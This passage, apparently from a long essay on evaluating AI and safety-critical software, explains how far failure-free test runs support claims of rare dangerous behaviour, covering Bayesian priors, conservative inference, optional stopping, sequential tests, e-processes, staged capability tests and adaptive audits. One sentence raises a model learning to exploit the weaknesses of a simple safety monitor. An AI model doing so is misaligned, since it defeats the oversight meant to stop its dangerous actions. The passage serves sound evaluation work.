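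The arithmetic is sound, but the limit depends on the alternative rate, the required cut in the odds and the number of trials. If the alternative is a rate of zero, the limit falls to about 0.7 in 100,000. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should want the odds cut by a factor of 100, which raises the limit to about 9 in 100,000. The number of trials, here 100,000, matters most. The researchers who predicted the time to a first unsafe response drew about 30 million responses from a small model, and with that many independent trials the limit would be about 1 in 22 million. For agent tasks that take hours each, even 100,000 trials may be impractical.

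A more searching test can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would find a dangerous behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without an event, if unsafe models had an event rate of 1 in 1,000 and acceptable ones 1 in 2,000. If the attackers would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

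Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the first, evaluators would have to try the attack on models they know to be dangerous, and Kaur says developers almost never report such a figure. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

### Predicting a million more trials

A company about to release a model may care less about the rate than about whether the behaviour will occur at all. Suppose that the model has completed n trials without an event and will run m more times in use. Under a uniform prior, the chance of no event in N trials, before any testing, is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N + 1). The chance that the next m trials have no event, given that the first n had none, is therefore

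[1/(n + m + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 trials without an event, the chance that the next 3,000 are also free of events is almost exactly 50%. The chance for the next million is 3,001/1,003,001, or about 0.3%, because going from 3,000 trials to a million takes more than eight doublings, and each has roughly a 50% chance of passing without an event. To reach a 95% chance of no event in a million further trials, the evaluator would first need about 19 million trials without one.

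A result of zero events supports short-range predictions much better than long-range ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures for safety software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99.0% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands and an 82% chance of none in the next 1,000.

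Now suppose the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the model is incapable of the behaviour. Half of the prior sits on p = 0, and the other half is uniform. The chance of no event in N trials is now 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)), and the prediction for a million more trials after 3,000 without an event becomes

(1 + 1/1,003,001) / (1 + 1/3,001) ≈ 99.97%

The same log thus gives a prediction of either 0.3% or 99.97%. Putting as much as 50% of the prior on zero explains only part of this difference. With just 1% on zero and the rest uniform, the prediction is still about 97%.

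Zero comes out as the most probable rate mainly because of the uniform part of the prior, which assigns 99.9% probability to rates above 1 in 1,000. Observing no events in 3,000 trials is strong evidence against nearly all of those rates, and the lower nonzero rates had almost no probability to begin with. The trials provide very little evidence for a rate of zero over a rate of 1 in 150,000, at which 3,000 trials would contain no event 98% of the time. A million trials at that rate would produce six or seven events on average.

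### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some safety requirements are too strict to verify by testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises their argument that gaining enough confidence in what they called ultra-high reliability would take an infeasible amount of testing if failure-free tests were the only evidence.

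In the best-known example, aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. They usually express this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

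The software must also stay the same throughout. *Functional safety* standards, which govern software in cars, trains and factories, allow developers to cite a record of failure-free use. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a summary of later work on the problem, the conditions for doing so rule out most software. The developer must not have updated the program, future use must match past use, and it must be certain that any failure would have been noticed. Companies update AI models every few months, so a count of uneventful trials may have to start again before it grows large.

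This conclusion applies only to evidence from testing. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program is correct, can support stronger claims by changing the prior. It is hard to include that evidence without letting an arbitrary prior determine the answer.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a solution in 2011, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the assessor uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test and reports that conclusion.

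In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) applied this to an assessor who can defend only a probability P₀ that the failure rate is exactly zero. They proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single rate, q. The prediction is then

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ]

and the assessor uses whichever q makes it smallest. A very high q is not the worst choice. If q were close to 1, a single uneventful trial would almost rule it out and leave zero as the only explanation. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior can therefore look pessimistic before the test and produce optimism afterwards, which is what happened with the uniform half above. The worst q is low enough to survive the test but high enough to cause trouble later.

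The table shows the predictions after 3,000 trials without an event. It includes Jeffreys' prior for a fixed sample, which gives more weight to low rates than a uniform prior does.

| Prior | Chance of no event in the next 3,000 trials | Chance of no event in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 71% | 5.5% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 99.98% | 99.97% |
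| Half on zero, half on the worst rate | 83% | 51% |

With the worst-case prior, the trials raise the predicted probability of no events in the next 3,000 trials from 50% to 83%. For the next million trials, the prediction rises less than one percentage point above the 50% probability that the evaluator initially gave to a rate of zero. If the evaluator gives a rate of zero only a 1% probability, the worst-case prediction for a million trials is about 1%, compared with 97% when the remaining probability is spread uniformly. A long-range prediction of no events is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking the rate is zero, or too close to zero to matter over that period.

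For simple conventional software, such reasons can include proofs and the track record of earlier products built by the same process. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining this assurance. A rate of exactly zero is also hard to defend for a language model that picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, since few outputs are strictly impossible.

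### Releasing in stages

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this reasoning explains how aviation certification really works. An aircraft might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. No regulator could predict the safety of that many flights from 1,000 tests. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in, say, six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they are evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

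*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more recent version for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. An AI company could expand access to a model in the same way. The chance that the model gets through a million runs without an event would still be 0.3% under the uniform prior, but the first event would be likely to come while few people were using the model. This helps only if someone notices the event and the company then stops.

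### How much testing a prior can save

Conservative Bayesian methods do not always require more testing than frequentist ones. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that has to be as safe as human drivers, whose fatality rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The usual frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative Bayesian method requires only 69 million. If the assessor is 10% confident of that, it requires 476 million.

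The calculation is short enough to apply to an AI model. Suppose that the evaluator needs to show a rate below b and has prior confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a much stricter goal, g. The worst prior puts θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above b. After n trials without an event, the odds that the rate is below b are

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − g)/(1 − b)]ⁿ

The second factor is the reciprocal of Kaur's likelihood ratio. For b = 1 in 1,000 and g = 1 in 100,000, the evaluator reaches 95% confidence after about 750 trials if θ is 90%, 2,970 if it is 50%, and 5,200 if it is 10%. The rule of three requires about 3,000. An evaluator who was already 95% sure that the goal was met would need no trials, so a regulator should examine the argument for θ as closely as the test results.

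No number of trials can support a bound lower than g, because the stated beliefs allow θ to equal g. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a similar limit for a vehicle that moves to a new setting. With 200 uneventful scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence in its safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 uneventful scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 89.9%, where it levels off. The starting beliefs and the targets determine that level.

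Replacing a full prior with a few defensible statements can also require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad took the uniform prior but kept only the total probability it gives to each of three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Predicting with 99.0% probability that the next 46 demands would be failure-free then required 46,861 failure-free demands instead of 4,602. They concede that even these partial statements will strongly influence the result for ultra-high reliability.

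### When more clean trials lower confidence

All these calculations treat trials as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if an assessor doubts this assumption, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce the confidence the assessor can justify.

Failures may come in long runs with long quiet stretches between them. A test that begins in a quiet stretch could continue for thousands of trials without a failure, even if the overall rate is unacceptable. Further failure-free trials in the same stretch are very weak evidence against this explanation. They gradually provide stronger evidence against the explanation that the trials are independent and the rate is low but above zero, because even a low rate should eventually produce a failure. If the assessor's initial confidence in the system was too weak, the explanation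 with long runs gradually becomes more probable.

For the same reason, Salako and Zhao found cases in which a few failures would justify more confidence than none. Isolated failures suggest that failures do not cluster. When testing an AI model, an evaluator can reduce the problem by restarting the environment for every trial and varying the conditions, so that the whole test does not fall within one stretch when failures are unlikely.

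### Two protections

Another way to respond to Littlewood and Strigini is to change the system rather than the statistics. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed systems with a complex main channel and a very simple backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The main channel is too complex to be perfect, but testing might show that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is simple enough that an assessor might put the chance that it has any dangerous flaw at only 1 in 1,000.

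The whole system fails only if the main channel fails and the backup is flawed, so multiplying the two figures gives 1 in a million. The assessor must then add the chance of a failure from a shared cause, such as a mistake in the requirements for both channels. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets this chance at 1 in 100,000, a limit from the British nuclear industry. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared cause. An AI developer who relies on a simple monitor to stop a model's dangerous actions could make the same calculation, but would have to explain why the model could not learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

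### Tasks tested stage by stage

Some dangerous tasks are too long for a model to finish by luck in a few trials. Evaluators can divide such a task into stages and start the model at each one, even if it could not have reached that stage unaided. Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models this way in 2024. One task had four stages, and the models failed all ten unassisted trials at each stage.

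In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make in a longer campaign before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one stage. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

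The calculation starts with the highest success rates consistent with the results. If all four stages have the same success rate s, the chance that all 40 attempts fail is (1 − s)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives s = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four stages is then s⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the *whole* task would have bounded its success rate at only 8.8%, so testing by stages appears to give a much tighter bound from the same number of trials.

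When failure erases all progress, the agent must pass four stages in a row to finish. Such a run can begin at B − 3 places in B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)s⁴. This bound stays below 1% up to B = 169, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. When the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, even with failures between them. At the same success rate, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in 11, and over 99.9% in 169.

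If progress is saved only at the halfway point, the general formula that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove for such checkpoints gives a limit of 20 attempts. This is between the limits for these two cases, but much closer to the lower one. The gap between the two cases widens with stricter targets. To show that a four-stage task has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed trials if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

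These limits rest on several assumptions. The evaluator must fix the number of trials at each stage in advance, and the trials' results must be independent. In deployment, the agent must go through the stages in order, with no shortcut or alternative route, and every attempt must count towards the limit. Most importantly, the agent's chance of passing a stage must never be higher in deployment than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and say that the test does not check it.

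The assumption would fail if the agent learned from its failures, if it reached a stage better prepared than the evaluator's starting point allowed, or if a hidden factor affected every stage. For example, suppose the agent succeeds at every stage when the instructions use a certain unusual phrasing and fails at every stage otherwise, and 8.8% of campaigns use that phrasing. Testing the stages separately, each with newly drawn instructions, would show an 8.8% success rate at every stage. Multiplying the four rates would give 1 in 16,600, but the agent would finish the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns.

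## Can an evaluator keep testing until the model passes?

A model that meets its target will still sometimes produce an event during a test that allows none. The evaluator must then fail the model, run more trials, or send it back for changes and retest it. Littlewood and Wright studied this choice in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software.

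The design allowed the software to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. The target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simpler backup that used no software. Separately from the licensing process, the utility company offered the regulator a statistical demonstration using a simulator that could generate realistic demands. Each simulated demand is a trial, and each failure is an event.

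### Moving the target

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 trials with no events, 6,636 with one event, or 8,403 with two. Each total is correct if the evaluator chose it in advance. Suppose instead that an evaluator plans 4,603 trials, extends the test to 6,636 if an event occurs, and extends it again to 8,403 after a second event.

If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing at the first total is 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or 1.0%. To pass at the second total, the model must produce exactly one event, and that event must come in the first 4,603 trials, since otherwise the model would already have passed. The chance of this is

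4,603 × 0.001 × 0.999⁶⁶³⁵ ≈ 0.60%

To pass at the third total, the model must produce its first event by trial 4,603, its second by trial 6,636, and no others. This possibility adds another 0.45 percentage points to the probability of a false pass. That probability therefore rises from 1.0% at the first total to about 1.6% at the second and 2.0% at the third, although the evaluator would report 99% confidence each time.

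An evaluator who had planned 6,636 trials from the start, with one event allowed, would have kept the risk at 1.0%. Under that plan, a model with no events in the first 4,603 trials and two in the next 2,033 would fail. The evaluator who moves down the list would pass the same model after 4,603 trials, before either event occurred.

Allowing a third event raises the risk to about 2.4%, and allowing a fourth raises it to about 2.7%. With no limit on the number of events, a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is certain to pass eventually, though it may take an extremely long time. At 95% confidence, the risk starts at 5% and rises to 7.6% after one extension and 9.4% after two.

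Extending the test increases the chance of a false pass most when the true rate is close to the limit. At a true rate of 2 in 1,000, two extensions raise that chance only from about 0.010% to 0.012% under the 99% standard.

Optional stopping can raise the error rate much more when the tester has many chances to stop. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies, each with 100 interim looks at the results. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies. The reactor evaluator gets only one new chance to pass after each event, so the error rate grows more slowly.

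### Fixing the fault and testing again

The reactor's regulator would not accept software with a known fault, whatever the upper bound. After a failure, the engineers would have to find the fault, remove it and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as completely new and repeat the original test. This seemed conservative because it gave no credit for the trials the software had passed before it failed.

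But it also ignored the failure. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the next test should be if the evaluator kept all the earlier evidence. They used a uniform prior, which gives totals of 4,602, 6,635 and 8,402 trials, each one trial lower than the frequentist total. They also assumed that the repair had not improved the failure rate, because nobody could know how much of that rate the fault had caused.

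Under these assumptions, if the software fails on trial s, the next test needs 6,635 − s trials without a failure. That is 6,634 trials after a failure on the first trial, and 5,635 after a failure on trial 1,000. Repeating the original 4,602-trial test is too lenient in both cases. The two approaches require the same number of trials if the failure comes on trial 2,033. If it comes on trial 4,602, only 2,033 more trials are needed, so repeating the original test is stricter than necessary.

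Repeating the same test also guarantees an eventual pass, even if the engineers never improve anything. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 99,000 trials on average to get 4,603 in a row without an event.

Littlewood and Wright preferred to set the requirement as a prediction, such as a given chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands. They calculated this chance with the uniform-prior formula, which gives a 50% chance that 3,000 failure-free trials will be followed by 3,000 more without a failure. To compare the two approaches, they chose predictions that 4,602 failure-free trials would just satisfy. The table shows the total number of trials each requirement needs as failures accumulate.

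| Failures so far | 99% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% chance of no failure in the next 46 | 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 27,734 | 30,024 |

The predictions require more trials because they depend mainly on the average of the posterior, which is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n trials. One failure doubles this average, so the evaluator needs about twice as many trials to bring it back down. The same failure raises the 99% bound by only 44%. Under the prediction-based rule, even after a failure on trial 4,602, the next test takes 4,627 trials, which is longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright proved that this happens for any prediction that covers more than one demand.

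The order of the trials also matters. It was convenient to run the reactor tests in batches by type of accident, such as pipe breaks. The first failure in that order would not have been the first in a random order, so the testers could not stop there and had to finish all the planned trials. AI test suites grouped by type of task have the same problem.

None of these rules allows for a repair that makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright admitted that a bad repair could raise the failure rate by any amount, but left the problem unsolved. It is probably more serious for AI models than for conventional software, because retraining a model to remove one behaviour can change its responses to unrelated requests. The old trials may therefore be weak evidence about the new version, which is a good reason to start again with a full test, using new prompts that the developer has not used in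 training.

But starting again with each version creates another way to get a false pass. Suppose that a developer makes ten versions of a model, all of them unacceptable, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own test. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The developer can then release that version with a correctly calculated 95% bound. Readers will be misled unless they know about the other nine.

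One solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the versions. With ten versions and a limit of 1 in 1,000, each would have to complete 5,296 trials without an event instead of 2,995. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each later one. The first version then needs 3,688 trials without an event, and each later one needs about 693 more than the one before. The total chance of a false pass stays below 5%, however many versions the developer submits.

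### Armitage's charge

A Bayesian who keeps the same prior does not adjust the posterior for the stopping rule. Many Bayesians count this as an advantage, but the medical statistician Peter Armitage saw it as a weakness at the 1959 meeting in London. Savage and colleagues record his complaint about investigators who stop once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Anyone using p-values can reach any level of significance by collecting data for long enough. Armitage asked whether an investigator could also push the true value as far as they liked into the tail of the posterior.

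Savage replied that this was as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine. He imagined an urn containing either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone who wants to convince others that the urn is mostly red draws balls one at a time, with replacement, until the likelihood ratio in favour of red exceeds 10.

Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3. After r red and b black balls the ratio is 3ʳ⁻ᵇ, which first exceeds 10 when the person has drawn three more red balls than black. If most of the balls are actually black, the chance of ever getting that far ahead is 1 in 27, however long the person keeps drawing.

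In general, the probability that the likelihood ratio against a true hypothesis ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long the test continues. Suppose hypothesis B is true, A is false, and the tester stops as soon as the ratio in favour of A reaches k. Every record that ends this way is at least k times as probable under A as under B. The total probability of these records under A is at most 1, so their total probability under B is at most 1/k.

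In Savage's example, the ratio goes directly from 9 to 27, so every successful record has a ratio of exactly 27. If most of the balls are red, the test is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success if most are black is therefore exactly 1/27.

### The limits of Savage's reply

The urn contains one of two known mixtures, but in a safety test the hypothesis that the event rate is at least 1 in 1,000 covers infinitely many rates. Statisticians call such a hypothesis *composite*. A Bayesian averages the likelihood over a prior for the rates that each hypothesis allows, and the ratio of the two averages is the *Bayes factor*. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, explain that the 1/k bound then holds only on average over the prior, which they call a "semi-frequentist" guarantee.

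The reactor test shows how weak this can be. Under a uniform prior, the odds that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 start at 1 to 999. A pass at 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1, so the Bayes factor must reach 99 × 999, or 98,901. An evaluator who keeps testing until the model passes therefore has at most a 1 in 98,901 chance of a false pass, averaged over all failure rates above 1 in 1,000.

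However, if the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the same evaluator is certain to get a false pass eventually. The Bayesian totals are only one trial lower than the frequentist ones, and an evaluator who moves down either list without limit will get a pass. The average chance of a false pass is tiny because the uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1 in 100, where a false pass almost never happens.

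In Armitage's example, the unknown quantity was an average that could be positive or negative. Savage agreed that if it was very slightly negative, a determined sampler would almost certainly convince a Bayesian that it was positive. His defence was that this Bayesian had started out very sure that the average was not close to zero.

The statistician David Cox objected that using such a prior partly prejudged the question, because it gave very little probability to any narrow range near zero. Savage accepted that these priors were unsuitable for many real problems, but he thought adopting a method that conflicted with every prior went too far.

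Cox's objection seems important for AI models because developers may keep changing a model until it seems likely to pass, so rates just above the limit may be common. But a false pass does the least harm at those rates, since a rate of 1.01 in 1,000 is hardly more dangerous than 0.99 in 1,000.

In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) tested how much the prior matters. They simulated 20,000 experiments under the hypothesis that a new fertiliser has no effect on the height of wheat, and another 20,000 under the hypothesis that it has some effect. Each experiment stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 samples.

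When they drew the size of the effect from the prior, the stated odds were accurate, so results with odds of 10 to 1 were right about ten times as often as they were wrong. When they instead fixed the effect at 30 centimetres, experiments that stopped early overstated the odds significantly, while those with a fixed sample size had only a small error. They conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior adequately represents real beliefs can fully handle optional stopping, and that most priors used in practice are chosen partly for convenience.

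The guarantee is weaker still if the prior is improper, because one cannot average over a prior with infinite total probability. Hendriksen and colleagues recover a version of it by requiring the test to continue until there are enough data to make the posterior proper. In special cases the guarantee holds for every value of a background quantity, such as an unknown standard deviation, but de Heide and Grünwald note that this never works for the quantity under test, which here is the event rate. If the prior depends on the stopping rule, as Jeffreys' prior does for yes/no trials, an evaluator has to choose a stopping rule before they can specify the prior.

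These limits affect current AI testing. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the posterior after each trial to choose the next prompt, which relies on the posterior staying valid when earlier results guide the choice. On two sets of agent tasks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer trials than spreading them evenly across prompts. It saved little on 100 harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them in the same way. Tests for rare dangerous behaviour are likely to resemble the harmful requests.

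### A test that can continue

An evaluator can use Savage's bound without averaging over a prior by choosing two specific rates to compare. Abraham Wald developed this method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in the 1940s. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is the lowest unacceptable rate and the developer hopes to show that the true rate is more like 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

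no event: multiply by 0.9999/0.999 ≈ 1.0009

event: multiply by 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1

The model passes when the ratio reaches 20. By the 1/k bound, a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the evaluator checks after every trial and sets no limit on the number of trials. The ratio reaches 20 after 3,327 trials if no events occur. Each event divides the ratio by 10, and it takes about 2,557 more trials without an event to make up for that.

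The guarantee also covers every rate above 1 in 1,000. At a rate of p, a trial multiplies the ratio on average by

0.1p + 1.0009(1 − p)

With the exact multiplier, this equals 1 at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and is below 1 at every higher rate, so more dangerous models are even less likely to pass. The reactor evaluator's Bayes factor lacked this property.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only a guess, and a bad guess affects the length of the test but not its guarantee. If the guess is right, the model passes after about 4,470 trials on average. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 is also acceptable, but it has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. (It would pass the usual test of 2,995 trials with no events allowed only 22% of the time.)

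Wald's full test also has a lower boundary, at which the model fails, so the evaluator doesn't have to test a bad model indefinitely. If this boundary is a ratio of 1/20, two events early in the test are enough to fail the model. By the same bound with the two rates swapped, a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of failing.

### Betting against an unacceptable rate

The same calculation also describes a series of bets. The evaluator starts with £1 and bets that the event rate is below 1 in 1,000, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000. In the test above, each trial without an event adds about 0.09% to the evaluator's money, and each event removes 90% of it. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, nobody can expect to profit from these bets, so turning £1 into £20 is strong evidence that the rate is lower.

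The evaluator's money is an example of an *e-process*. An e-process for a hypothesis is a running score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an average of at most 1 under any stopping rule. For a composite hypothesis, the average must be at most 1 for every rate it includes. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the general form of Savage's bound, known as Ville's inequality: if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the score ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

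The boldest bet is that the event rate is exactly zero. Each uneventful trial then multiplies the evaluator's money by 1/0.999, and it reaches £20 after 2,995 trials, the same number as in a fixed-sample test. But if the event happens even once, the evaluator loses all the money and has nothing left to bet.

An evaluator can also split the money between bets, because an average of e-processes is an e-process. The table shows how many trials a model needs in order to pass each test, including one that bets half the money on a rate of zero and half on a rate of 1 in 10,000.

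| Events so far | Fixed sample, chosen in advance | Bet on 1 in 10,000 | Bet on zero | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 | 2,995 | 3,139 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,885 | cannot pass | 6,655 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,443 | cannot pass | 9,213 |

The fixed-sample totals are lower, but the evaluator has to choose one row before testing. With the betting totals, the evaluator can move down the column after each event without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%. For a model that produces one event, the bet on 1 in 10,000 requires 1,143 more trials than a fixed-sample test that allowed exactly one event.

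Not every method that permits optional stopping suits rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's responses until an interval around the observed violation rate lies entirely on one side of a limit. The interval is valid after every trial, with a half-width of

√(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the permitted chance of error. This width does not depend on the number of violations. With δ at 5% and no violations, the method needs about 300 trials to show a rate below 10%, compared with 29 for a fixed sample. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3.4 million, over 1,000 times as many as the bet on zero.

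E-processes can also produce estimates. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to stop scoring a benchmark once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Unlike the credible intervals in optstop, these intervals do not need a prior to guarantee their error rate. But stopping at a target width has the same weakness for very small rates as in optstop.

Testing many versions is still a problem. If the evaluator starts again with £1 for each of ten unacceptable versions, the chance of reaching £20 at least once can be 40%. The evaluator has to set a higher target for each version, such as £200, to keep the overall chance below 5%.

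### Showing that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply sequential testing to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. To assess such a claim, they test whether the model's success rate is below a stated safety threshold. They argue that evaluators readily show that a model *can* do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do so at rates that matter for policy.

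Their sequential probability ratio test gives the same guarantees as a fixed-sample test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on which fixed-sample test is used for comparison. In the example above, a model that never produces the behaviour passes the sequential test after 3,327 trials. That is 47% fewer than the 6,294 trials of a fixed-sample test that allows two events, but 11% more than the 2,995 trials of one that allows none. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the two-event test 97% of the time and the zero-event test only 74% of the time. Sequential testing therefore saves trials for evaluators who want to avoid failing good models, but not for those who would fail a model after one event anyway.

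Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were *underpowered* at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. These reports had too few trials to have a good chance of supporting the claims, even if the claims were true. Kaur's audit of test suites found a similar shortage of trials.

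They provide two corrections for an evaluator who tests several capabilities at once. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error equally among the tests, as in the example of the ten versions. Evaluators need a correction if their report clears each capability separately and they want to limit the chance of wrongly clearing any of them. A developer who will release a model only if it passes every test does not need one for the release decision. If any capability is unacceptable, the model can be released only if that capability passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

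### Audits that choose the next case

The analysis so far assumes that every trial has the same event rate, but human testers often choose the next case based on what went wrong in earlier ones. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops e-processes for such audits, which often have only 10 to 50 cases.

Such an audit cannot estimate a model's average performance, because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. It can test whether the model has a *failure mode*, meaning a sufficiently common group of cases on which its accuracy falls below a required level. Zhou and colleagues run two tests at once:

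- The *model's null hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. If the e-process against it reaches 20, the auditor has found a failure mode.
- The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m cases. If the e-process against this one reaches 20, the model has passed the audit.

The hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without a correction. The auditor can fail a model early but cannot pass it before case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before then, because the results so far cannot rule out that the auditor is about to find a failure mode.

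In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's answers to 448 difficult science questions. The required accuracy was 85%, and in the most severe case the simulated accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. The budget m was 40 cases, and each audit could use up to 250. They ran 100 simulations for each setting. An auditor who knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases to confirm it. Other auditors had to learn from the results, using a small neural network that predicted which questions the model would get wrong.

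The best method kept revising its estimate of the failure rate and spread its bets over the different times at which the auditor might find the weakness. Auditors who chose their sampling plan in advance did much worse, often passing models whose failure mode they had missed. The models really had passed those audits, so this was not a statistical error, but Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof that a model is robust.

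They also tested a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from patients' medical notes. It agreed with human reviewers on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the required level of 83%. Among the auditors that had to learn which categories were weaker, the same method again had the best chance of detecting the problem, and it concentrated on those categories.

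These audits were short mainly because the failures were common. If the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 40%, each wrong answer multiplies the e-process by 0.60/0.15, or 4. Three wrong answers in a row take it to 64, well past 20. If the limit is instead an event rate of 1 in 1,000, and the auditor has already found a group of cases with a rate of 1 in 100, confirming that this group exceeds the limit would still take more than 200 trials on average. Finding the group could take many more.

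## When do test trials misrepresent the deployed model?

The bound of 3/n after n trials without an event holds only if the tests match real use, are independent of one another and reveal any failures. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists these conditions from the functional safety standard IEC 61508.

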